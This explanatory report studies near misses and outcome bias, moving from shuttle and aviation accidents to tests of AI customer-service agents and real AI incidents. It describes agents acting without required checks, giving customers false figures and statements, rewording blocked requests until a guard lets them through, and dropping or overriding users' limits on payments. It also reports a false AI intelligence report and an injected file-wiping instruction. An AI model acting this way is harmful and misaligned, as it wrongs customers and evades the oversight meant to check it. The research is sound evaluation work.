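| Hospital scenarios (Kundu and colleagues) | Yes, they wrote the scenarios | Yes, as a success or a failure | No, only expected reporting |
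| Hurricane Dorian (de Wolf and colleagues) | Yes, the storm missed Florida | No, only about flood risk in general | No, only changes in feelings and beliefs |
| Basketball (Lefgren and colleagues) | Yes, from close scores and free throws | No | Yes, through line-up changes |

Neither these studies nor the experiments can show that treating a lucky escape as a success leads to more accidents later. When accidents are rare, detecting such an effect requires a very large sample. If one accident followed every 10,000 lucky escapes that people treated as warnings, and treating escapes as successes doubled that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 escapes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Accident investigators can instead work backwards from a single disaster to the escapes that came before it, but knowing the outcome may make the earlier warnings look clearer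 than they were at the time.

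## Accident inquiries that found earlier escapes read as safety

Investigators of two space shuttle losses and a mid-air collision near Washington found that the organisations involved had encountered the same hazard many times without an accident. A fourth inquiry examined a spaceflight in which nobody died. The investigators in all four inquiries had internal memos, test results and radar tracks that researchers rarely see, so they could often trace who knew about an earlier escape and what they concluded from it.

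### Seal erosion before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, a main one and a backup, with putty to shield them from the heat. Neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

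The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that gas had damaged an O-ring as early as the shuttle's second flight.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a main ring | Did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged main rings in two joints | Accepted that some erosion might happen again |
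| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had got past main rings and, for the first time, heated a backup ring | Judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | One main ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, but the backup held | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The argument for flying in 1984 was that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, by Thiokol's calculation, and that a ring missing 0.095 inches had held pressure in a laboratory test. This left a margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring lost nearly twice the calculated maximum.

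Managers blamed a leak check whose pressure had been too low to expose a bad seal, so they raised it. But the check could blow holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. The nozzle joints had damage or leakage on 12% of flights at the lowest test pressure, compared with 88% at the highest. NASA and Thiokol managers told the commission they had known about this side effect.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman replied that a new bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, because the beam was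 not supposed to crack at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, so the damage on past flights could not show how severe it might be on later ones.

Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. At a risk of 1 in 100, a run that long would still happen 79% of the time, so it did little to support the managers' estimate. The damaged O-rings from earlier flights were much better evidence, and they supported the engineers' estimate.

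On most of the damaged flights, the main ring sealed because enough rubber was left, but nobody had designed that margin to allow for burning. In April 1985 a safeguard did work, when the main ring in a nozzle joint failed and the backup ring held. But Challenger's leak was in a field joint, between two segments of the booster, where rising pressure could bend the metal away from the backup ring.

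NASA had formally recognised this weakness in December 1982 and waived its requirement for a dependable backup the following March, but flight reviews kept citing the backup as a reason to accept the risk. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned that if a main ring failed in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held.

Mild weather had also helped. In Thiokol's tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with metal moving away from it. At 75°F the ring lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The coldest earlier launch had a joint temperature of 53°F, and Challenger's was 31°F.

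In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to close its open reports on O-ring erosion, although engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission investigating the Challenger accident asked a Thiokol manager why he had proposed this, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, a NASA tracking entry listed the problem as closed, which managers later called a mistake. According to the commission, the people who made the final decision to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings.

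### Normalisation of deviance, and foam strikes before Columbia

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch Challenger and called what had happened "normalisation of deviance". People depart from a standard, nothing bad follows, and they gradually come to accept the departure. This can happen without anyone knowingly breaking rules. In Vaughan's account, NASA's managers largely followed the agency's procedures, while the amount of damage those procedures allowed kept growing.

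Normalisation differs from a single biased judgment because each escape changes the standard for judging the next. An engineer who compares new damage with the last flight's may see little change, even if the damage would alarm the original designer. NASA's tracking system made this worse. The commission found that the system followed up only problems "outside the data base" of earlier flights, so a fault could drop out of the system once it became familiar.

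Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle after a similar history. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of foam insulation had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the heat protection on the front of the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that NASA's original requirements did not permit the shuttle's external tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. But foam had come off the tank on most flights with good pictures. Technicians repaired the resulting pits in the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem instead of a danger to the crew, and each safe landing seemed to confirm that view.

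In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the same area of the tank struck one of the shuttle Atlantis's boosters. Managers allowed two more shuttle flights, the second of them Columbia's, before anyone had solved the problem.

The tiles could lose some material and still protect the shuttle, but nobody had designed the wing's leading edge to withstand a large piece of foam. Earlier crews had survived mainly because of the size of the pieces and where they struck. On a 1988 flight of Atlantis, debris from a booster knocked off an entire tile. The gap happened to be over a thick metal plate for mounting an antenna, which helped stop the heat from burning through.

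### Close encounters before the Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River with an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's 200-foot limit would have been only about 75 feet below a landing airliner. The gap was smaller farther out over the river.

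The hazard was visible in radar data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

Radar can't show how many of these encounters were lucky escapes. Controllers relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it, and pilots may have done this in many of the wider encounters.

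Some encounters ended safely because a safeguard worked. On 78 occasions from 2021 to 2024, an airliner's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, descend or level off because of a helicopter. But the systems issued no such instructions below 900 feet during a descent, so they could not do so where Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33. There, safety depended on pilots seeing each other and on timing. Only about 7% of aircraft landing towards the north used runway 33, which limited how often both paths were in use at once.

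The 900-foot cut-off also hid the danger. An industry data-sharing programme had identified some risk near two bridges from the systems' instructions, but it could not detect such events closer to the airport, where the systems gave no instructions. The systems still gave simpler traffic warnings at lower heights, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save them for the programme.

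Several organisations had part of the evidence.

| Who | What they had | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control | Radar tracks, reports from controllers and automatic risk flags | Staff did not routinely use the tracks to count close encounters |
| PSA Airlines, which operated the airliner | Its pilots' reports and some cockpit data | It had no access to the FAA's radar data on close encounters and identified no heightened risk |
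| The US Army | A voluntary near-miss reporting tool | It held no reports from the area, and the Army rarely used outside data |
| Controllers at the airport | Direct experience of the traffic | They proposed changes to the route, which the FAA did not adopt |

FAA software designed to pick out risky encounters flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classed none as a near mid-air collision. The NTSB found that reviewers were mainly checking whether people had complied with the rules. An encounter could therefore pass review no matter how close it was, as long as everyone had followed procedure.

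The Army also missed a recurring altitude problem. In data from the 13 months up to the accident, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The Army had no programme for analysing its helicopters' flight data, so its safety staff did not know how common this was.

Some controllers did recognise the danger. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. Members recalled getting little explanation of why senior managers did not act. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground. In the terms of the psychological studies, the controllers saw the 2013 event as a "vulnerable" near miss, but they had no power to move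 the route.

The NTSB applied Vaughan's idea to visual separation. Helicopter crews had learned that asking for it kept traffic moving, and one Army instructor admitted sometimes answering a traffic call before seeing the other aircraft if it was far away. On the night of the collision, the instructor in the helicopter twice told the controller that the airliner was in sight, but the investigators concluded that he had never positively identified it. Years without a collision had given controllers little reason to doubt such reports.

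Better information might have helped, since one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning, apparently during the investigation, that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' collision-avoidance systems.

### A mishap in which the crew came home

Boeing's Starliner spacecraft took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024, on its first crewed test flight. On the approach, five of its 28 small manoeuvring thrusters failed, and it temporarily could not manoeuvre properly. Flight controllers restored four of the thrusters, and the spacecraft docked. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that the mission, planned for 8 to 14 days, lasted 93. NASA brought Starliner back empty, and the astronauts returned safely in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

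In February 2026 NASA published an investigation report on Starliner's crewed flight and classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. *NASA Reclassifies Starliner Crew Flight As A Class A Mishap* (Cowing, 2026) treats this as a change from an earlier classification. *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (Astronomy, 2026) points out that the decision put a flight with no deaths in the same category as Challenger and Columbia.

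NASA classified the Starliner test flight as a top-level mishap because of the loss of control and the financial cost, according to ARY News' *Boeing Starliner test flight labeled top-level mishap by NASA* (2026). The loss of control is a reason to take the event seriously even though nobody was hurt. Cost is an outcome, so a scale that counts it could give an equally dangerous failure a lower rating because it happened to cost less.

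Both design and luck seem to have protected the crew during the approach. The spacecraft was designed with spare thrusters, but nobody could have counted on controllers being able to get the failed ones working again. Thrusters had also failed on an uncrewed test in 2022 that still docked with the station, so a successful docking was already poor evidence that the propulsion system was sound.

As a safeguard, NASA kept the crew off Starliner for the journey home, which was possible because a second company's spacecraft was available. Starliner then landed safely, and outcome bias could make the precaution look unnecessary.

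### What accident histories leave out

Most major inquiries start with a disaster and work backwards. Tinsley writes that many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses. That can be true even if almost all ignored near misses are never followed by a disaster.

Suppose 1,000 airports ignore repeated close calls and 5 of them later have a collision. All five inquiries will find ignored warnings, even though the other 995 airports ignored them too and had no collision. To learn whether ignoring the warnings mattered, investigators would also need the collision rate at similar airports that acted on such warnings. Airline statistics can help because they include near misses with no later accident.

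Feynman partly filled this gap by examining parts of the shuttle that had not failed. The main engines worked properly on Challenger's last flight, but NASA had relaxed its rules for them too. The original rule required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the operating time NASA wanted to approve.

After cracks appeared in some turbine blades, NASA allowed blades to run for as long as the earliest cracked ones had, without halving that time as a safety margin. It also defended the rules by counting a blade as failed only if it broke completely. Feynman considered this decline in standards closely analogous to what had happened with the booster seals. If an engine had exploded, investigators would have found a similar record of accepted warnings. Normalising such warnings seems to have been a wider weakness at NASA, so it is a poor guide to which part would fail first.

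Hindsight makes warnings look easier to find than they were. Airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 collision-avoidance instructions per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. An analyst who looked only at that measure would have investigated more than a hundred other airports first. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the accident board that even after the collision, early and later estimates of close encounters conflicted.

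*Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, sums up the Challenger commission's verdict as one of failure to prevent "a predictable accident". The strongest support for that view is the link between cold weather and joint damage. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had heat damage or leakage in the field joints, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven affected would be about 1 in 300.

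On the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F and showed no clear pattern. Leaving out the flights without damage was a selection error. The commission knew which part had failed and could choose its dividing line after seeing the data, so the figure of 1 in 300 probably overstates how clear the pattern was before the launch.

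Memos written before an accident are better evidence of what people could have known, and Boisjoly wrote his warning six months before Challenger was lost. But investigators choose which memos to quote, and they naturally choose those about the part that failed. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who approved the 1983 waiver, testified that the boosters had then seemed "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Managers presumably also received warnings about parts that worried them more but never caused a disaster.

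## Tests of AI agents that count lucky passes as successes

Unlike accident investigators, researchers who test AI agents can run the same task hundreds of times and keep a full log of every run. But many of their tests use outcome-only scoring, which grades an agent by the final state it leaves and ignores almost everything in the log. A careless run that happens to end well gets full marks, much as human raters favour decisions that turned out well. In 2026 several research groups reviewed the logs of passing runs and found many rule violations, though the share of runs with violations depends heavily on which rules they counted.

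### A cancellation that passes by luck

Most of this work uses τ-bench ("tau-bench") or one of its later versions. An agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, the scoring program compares the company's database with the state a correct run would leave. Some versions also check part of what the agent told the customer.

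*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, so the agent should look up the reservation and check the date. In several runs, agents cancelled the flight without checking. The customer was telling the truth, so the database ended up correct and the run passed.

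An agent that works this way would also cancel for a customer who had booked a month earlier and lied. No safeguard ensured that this customer was honest, so a wrongful refund was avoided by luck. Unlike the deletion in the password case, the cancellation went through, and it was correct. The danger was in how the agent made its decision, and how close it came to causing harm depends on how many customers make false claims.

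If a test includes dishonest customers, as τ-bench does, outcome-only scoring will penalize an agent that never checks, because over enough runs it will cancel for the wrong people. But the size of the penalty depends on how many of the test's customers lie. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent never checks and makes no other mistakes, while another always checks but mishandles 3% of its cases. If 2% of the test's customers lie, the agent that never checks scores 98% and the careful agent 97%. If 10% of real customers start lying once they hear that the airline believes them, the first agent's success rate falls to 90%, while the careful agent's stays at 97%. Anyone reading the log could have seen from the first run which agent checked.

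### Finding the missing look-up

Rabinovich and colleagues adapted ToolGuard, a system some of them had helped build, to detect these cases. ToolGuard uses a language model to turn a written policy into guard code, short programs that check whether a change to the database is allowed. The guard for cancellations fetches the reservation and compares its booking time with the current time. ToolGuard normally runs this code before each change and blocks any that breaks the policy.

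The researchers instead ran the guard code on finished conversations. For each change the agent had made, their program ran the guard with the same details, such as the reservation number. Whenever the guard needed to look something up, the program searched the earlier part of the log for that look-up, or for another that would have given the same information. For example, an agent can learn that a flight is available by requesting its status or by searching for available flights on the route. If the agent had not looked up the information the guard needed and the run still passed, it was a near miss.

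They tested six models on 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. The published rates are near misses as a share of all runs in which the agent changed the database, including runs that failed. The last column shows near misses as a share of the passing runs instead.

| Model | Runs that passed | Near misses as a share of runs that changed the database | Near misses as a share of runs that passed |
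|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 52% | 17.3% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 73% | 14.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 14.0% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 12.1% | 12% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 60% | 8.6% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 39% | 8.4% | 16% |

Qwen appears to have the lowest rate in the third column, but Rabinovich and colleagues advise caution. Qwen changed the database in 144 of its 200 runs, sometimes against policy. Its many failures make its near misses look rarer, but among its passing runs they were about as common as for GPT-5-chat. Each model had only 8 to 17 near misses, so the exact order means little.

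The most common mistake was moving a customer onto a flight without checking its status, although the policy only lets agents book flights marked "available". Some agents also charged or refunded the payment method from the original reservation without checking that it was still valid. Models with more visible policy violations did not clearly have more near misses, so counting visible failures is a poor way to estimate hidden ones.

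### Passing runs with other faults

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for a wider range of faults in τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. Under their "gated" score, a run counts as a success only if it passes the benchmark and meets six further conditions. The agent must follow the policy, describe it correctly, report data accurately and have actually done what it says it did. It must also respect the customer's stated wishes and answer their questions. They call a run that passes the benchmark but fails any of the six conditions a "corrupt success". They used GPT-5 to judge the logs, including those from its own runs.

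| Model | Retail success rate, original and gated | Airline success rate, original and gated | Corrupt share of successes, retail and airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79%, 58% | 60%, 44% | 27%, 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61%, 27% | 48%, 30% | 56%, 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68%, 16% | 40%, 9% | 76%, 78% |

The gated score changed the ranking in retail, where Mistral had beaten Kimi on the original score but fell well behind it on the gated one. GPT-5 stayed first in both sets of tasks, and the airline order did not change. Reliability fell further than the averages suggest. GPT-5 passed 58% of retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% once the six conditions applied, and no other model did better.

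Many of these runs are not near misses, because the customer would have suffered harm that the benchmark doesn't measure. Mistral charged a customer $209 after agreeing on $69. Kimi told a customer that their 11 pm flight left at 5 pm, but still got full marks because it had booked the right flight.

One GPT-5 run comes closer to a near miss. A customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member, and the agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member. It then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a "Gold member". The benchmark gave the run full marks because the agent had looked up the account and had not changed the database. The simulation stopped before the colleague could check her status, so we don't know whether the airline would have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

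In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) searched even more broadly for broken rules. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then check the agent's log against them. It found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect benchmark score.

In one of these runs, a customer asked the agent to find and cancel duplicate flight bookings. The agent cancelled the right two but didn't recheck the records to confirm that the cancellations had gone through. AgentPex also marked it down for telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", because the instructions forbid subjective comments. Either fault is enough to put a run among the 48, although an unconfirmed cancellation could leave a customer paying for a flight and the remark could hardly hurt anyone.

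### Invalid actions that the booking system refused

In the cancellation case, no safeguard acted. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes two runs in which one safeguard failed and another worked. The PolicyGuard system adds a verifier, a second language model that reads the conversation and approves or blocks each change the agent tries to make.

In the first run, the agent claimed that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. The verifier approved the change, but the booking system rejected it because the balance was too low. In the second run, the agent tried to use a flight that did not exist on the requested date. The verifier approved that too, and the booking system again rejected it. The database did not change, and both tasks got full marks in all four attempts.

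The booking system is designed to check balances and flight numbers, so a safeguard stopped both actions. The runs are good evidence that the booking system works, but they count against the verifier, which had relied on the agent's own claims. Outcome-only scoring gives these runs the same mark as the lucky cancellation and a run in which the agent checked everything. A developer who sees only the marks has no reason to treat any of the runs as a vulnerable near miss.

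The difference affects whether the next mistake will be stopped. The booking system will probably refuse the next overdrawn gift card, but it would not have refused a wrongful cancellation, because the airline's policy leaves the agent to check the cancellation rules. By the researchers' count, 29 of the policy's 43 rules depend on what the agent and customer said or on an earlier look-up, so a guard given only the details of the requested change can't check them.

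Kang and colleagues also adapted the near-miss measure to count individual database changes instead of whole runs. Without a guard, GPT 5.4 skipped a required look-up before 33.8% of its changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro before 18.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before 14.7%. PolicyGuard lowered these rates to 29.1%, 15.9% and 4.2%.

ToolGuard, which blocks changes using fixed code, raised them to 38.5%, 22.2% and 35.5%. The researchers attribute this to agents altering the details of a blocked request until it got through, still without doing the look-up. If so, a guard can stop visibly wrong changes while increasing the share of lucky ones among those that get through.

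### Passing more often while following fewer procedures

Tests on telephone support show how often an agent can reach the right outcome without following the right procedure. An agent fixing a customer's phone service should identify the customer, diagnose the fault before changing anything, get consent, make corrections in the right order and check the result. For *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), two of the researchers separately wrote checks for these steps from the company's policy and support manual, then reconciled their versions. The paper compares an unguided agent, PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide, a newer system that tracks where the agent is in the procedure and gives it the next step. All three used GPT 5.4 and attempted each of 40 tasks four times.

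The published percentages imply these counts.

| System | Passed on outcome | Passed and met every procedural check |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided agent | 79 of 160 | 28 of 160 (17.5%) |
| PolicyGuard | 88 of 160 | 21 of 160 (13.1%) |
| PolicyGuide | 142 of 160 | 90 of 160 (56.2%) |

PolicyGuard looks slightly better than no guard when judged on outcomes alone, but slightly worse when only runs that also followed the procedure count as successes. A gap of seven runs could easily be chance. Another plausible explanation is that PolicyGuard acts only when the agent tries to change the company's records, and much of the work of diagnosing a phone fault involves no such change.

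PolicyGuide did far better on both measures, but 52 of its 142 passing runs still missed at least one check. The unguided agent met 86% of the individual checks in its passing runs, so a typical faulty run left out a step or two rather than ignoring the whole procedure. The researchers designed both PolicyGuide and the checks that favoured it, so an independent test would be useful.

### Limits that agents lose but do not yet break

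*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for danger earlier, before any agent has done anything wrong. It uses 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparation but withholds permission for the final action. For example, a user might want an agent to check supplier payments and prepare a batch, but not to issue any payment without approval. The agents still have the tools to issue the payments.

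When agents in a team restate such a task for one another, the user's limit can weaken or disappear. The researchers count a run as a near miss if the limit is weakened or missing by the time the task reaches the agent doing the work, but that agent has not taken a reserved action. A test that checks only the final state can't find these cases, because nothing has gone wrong in the world yet.

The clearest results come from teams in which supervisors hand work down to other agents. The figures below are averages over four such arrangements.

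| Team | Runs that lost the user's limit | Runs with a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol throughout | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the lead, GPT-5.4 Nano doing the work | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano throughout | 1.7% | 9.4% |

The all-Sol team was the safest of the three when judged by its actions, but it lost the user's limit in nearly half its runs. The evaluator placed 92% of these losses at the first handover, when the lead agent restated the task. The restraint of the Sol agents further down the chain prevented harm. When the researchers replaced those agents with a cheaper model, the team lost the limit about as often but took reserved actions in about a quarter of runs.

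Sol's restraint may be quite dependable, so it is more like the database rule in the earlier example, which protected the company without anyone having planned it, than like an expired password. A company could remove this protection without realizing it by switching to cheaper workers. Passing on the limit isn't enough either, since the all-Nano team took reserved actions in many runs where the limit had been passed on.

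The researchers used a language model to decide whether an agent had lost the limit. Compared with human labels, the model missed about 17% of losses, and 4% of the losses it reported were false alarms. These errors are much too small to explain the difference between the teams led by Sol and the all-Nano team.

### Passes in which nothing happened

Some runs pass because a test counts an absence of change as success. Cao and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 correctly refused a customer's forbidden requests and then offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. She accepted, but the program playing her ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to make the booking. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the database had not changed, and would have failed it if the agent had made the booking.

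A case from ordinary software shows how long this kind of error can last. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate, a program that blocks a new version of software unless it passes a set of checks. The software being tested searched stored sensor readings for specified conditions. One of the databases it needed had not been set up in the test environment, so none of the checks that used that database ran.

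The gate ran neither of its two false-alarm checks and only six of its eight consistency checks. It counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none and reported a pass. A check that didn't run couldn't register a violation, so the less the gate tested, the easier it was to pass. It kept approving new versions for about two weeks. The only outward sign of the problem was that the run finished in 48 seconds, which looked like good performance.

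Jeon fixed the problem by adding a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release, and by comparing the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run. The next build failed six of the eight checks that had been passing for a fortnight. A developer could apply the same fix to an agent benchmark by separately reporting runs that ended before the agent could act.

The repaired gate still did not test whether each check could detect what it was meant to. Later work on the same system found a detector that had been triggering by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points because of a rounding quirk elsewhere. It, too, had looked the same as a detector with a wide margin.

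Jeon studied one anonymised system, which outsiders can't inspect, then searched for similar errors and found eight more. There is no record of how many systems had no such error, so the cases show how a silent pass can happen but not how often it does.

### How much the hidden faults matter

Some skipped steps are redundant, so a study that counts them all will exaggerate the danger. The most common violation AgentPex found was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid. It accounted for 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's passing and failing runs combined. It would be wrong to conclude that 83% of Claude's passes were lucky.

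One way to sort the steps is to ask whether any possible result of a step should have changed what the agent did next. Looking up the booking date passes this test because the date could have shown that the customer was ineligible, but sending a message separately does not. The test would exclude some steps that companies want for other reasons, such as leaving a clear record for auditors, but skipping those steps does not make a correct result lucky.

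Arithmetic is harder to classify. Claude correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507, but without the calculator tool its instructions required. Sharma and colleagues accept that a developer might see this as a sensible way to save time. But an agent that skips the calculator for easy sums may also skip it for hard ones. In one of Cao and colleagues' passing runs, Mistral quoted a total of $282 when the records implied $542.

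Some evidence links broken rules to bad outcomes. In the AgentPex study, runs that failed the benchmark averaged 56.9 out of 100 for following the rules on how to respond, compared with 70.2 for runs that passed. A randomly chosen failing run would score lower than a randomly chosen passing run about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if scores were unrelated to outcomes. The link is modest, and difficult tasks could cause both the broken rules and the failures.

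The labels also contain errors, which affect some results much more than others. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and found that seven were false alarms. Removing them lowers the corrupt share of successes to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral, so the main finding still holds. But they reviewed only the runs the judge had flagged, so they could not count the faults it missed.

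Rabinovich and colleagues' near-miss rates are more sensitive to the method. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs from two agents by hand and found a near-miss rate of 7% for each. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code that searched the logs, the results matched these labels perfectly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex often missed look-ups the agent had made, which raised the estimated rates to 17% and 20%. The published rates come from Claude Sonnet 4's code, but nobody checked its results by hand for the other four models.

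A language model can also misread the policy. PolicyGuard's automatically written checklist listed three free bags for some passengers who were allowed four under the airline's policy. Its verifier once blocked a valid change because the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" instead of the single word "yes". A rater who relied on such a checklist would record violations that never happened.

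Developers have released newer models since these studies, so the rates should not be applied to current agents. A fault can disappear with a change of model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly combined messages with tool use. GPT-4.1 did so 29 times, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, never did. But o4-mini was the only one of the three that changed customers' accounts without checking the customers' identity. None of the studies applied one measure to successive versions of the same model, so they can't show whether lucky passes are becoming rarer.

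A test that compares only final databases will miss a skipped check no matter which agent skips it. As agents pass more tasks, the outcome score will also become less useful for telling them apart, and differences in how they work may matter more to a company choosing between them.

The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them except MasDrift and Jeon's case study used versions of τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. A flaw in those tasks, or an unrealistic level of honesty in the simulated customers, would affect all the studies that used them. These studies also can't show how often a skipped check leads to harm, because a wrongful refund in a simulation doesn't cost anyone money.

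## AI incidents in which harm was averted, and what stopped it

Four AI incidents outside test environments in 2025 and 2026 either came close to causing serious harm or caused less than they might have. The evidence on what stopped or limited the harm ranges from code that outsiders can inspect to remarks by anonymous sources.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an analyst used AI to produce an intelligence report that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

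According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to write up the result in the usual format for such reports, which apparently made it look like conventional intelligence work.

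Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account, in which armed personnel were preparing to board a ship and military aircraft were in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report "only just before the planned operation" and found the chatbot's mistake. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

At the least, US forces would have boarded a foreign ship on false grounds. One source said the report "almost started a war", but a war would have needed further steps, such as armed resistance on the ship or retaliation by China. The remark shows how alarmed the source was, but it is weak evidence of how close a war was. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), neither did US Central Command, which is responsible for forces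 in the Middle East.

Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that CNN's report does not explain how officials discovered the error. Military procedure may have required someone to re-examine the intelligence before a boarding, in which case a safeguard stopped the operation, or an official may just have happened to have doubts, in which case the military was lucky. CNN's wording fits both explanations. The late discovery is not itself a sign of luck, since a required final review might also take place when aircraft are already in the air.

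Keating contrasts the incident with a case from 1983, when a Soviet early warning system reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly believed that the alarm was false and decided not to alert his superiors. Nobody had arranged for the officer on duty to disregard the alarm, and another officer might have passed it on, so by the definition used here, Petrov's good judgment was luck for everyone else. The same would be true of an official who checked the ship report only on a hunch. Yet people often picture someone like Petrov when they argue for keeping a "human in the loop".

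CNN found that parts of the US military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. This is only slight evidence that there was no dependable check, because a general rule about checking intelligence before a boarding could exist without a rule about AI.

On the first day of the war, the US struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Keating writes that the strike killed more than 150 people, mostly children, and was probably due to outdated data in a targeting system. Any review before the strike missed the error. But US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day, and they could presumably spend much longer checking the intelligence on a single Chinese ship.

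Many outlets covered the ship incident, but they relied on CNN and its four anonymous sources, so their agreement adds little evidence. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), three senior senators asked for inspectors general to investigate both this case and the Minab strike. Their letter also relied on public reports and referred only to "potential AI-hallucination".

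An inspector general could settle the question by finding out who examined the report and whether officials had examined the intelligence behind other boardings in the same way. The senators also asked whether there had been other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting that the public doesn't know about. The answer matters for judging any check, because one reported catch doesn't show how many errors got through.

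### The broken code in Amazon's coding assistant

404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that a hacker had added a malicious instruction to the Q Developer extension, which puts Amazon's AI assistant inside a popular code editor. The instruction was for the assistant to delete files on the user's computer and data in the user's cloud accounts. Amazon released it to customers in version 1.84.0 on 17 July 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*.

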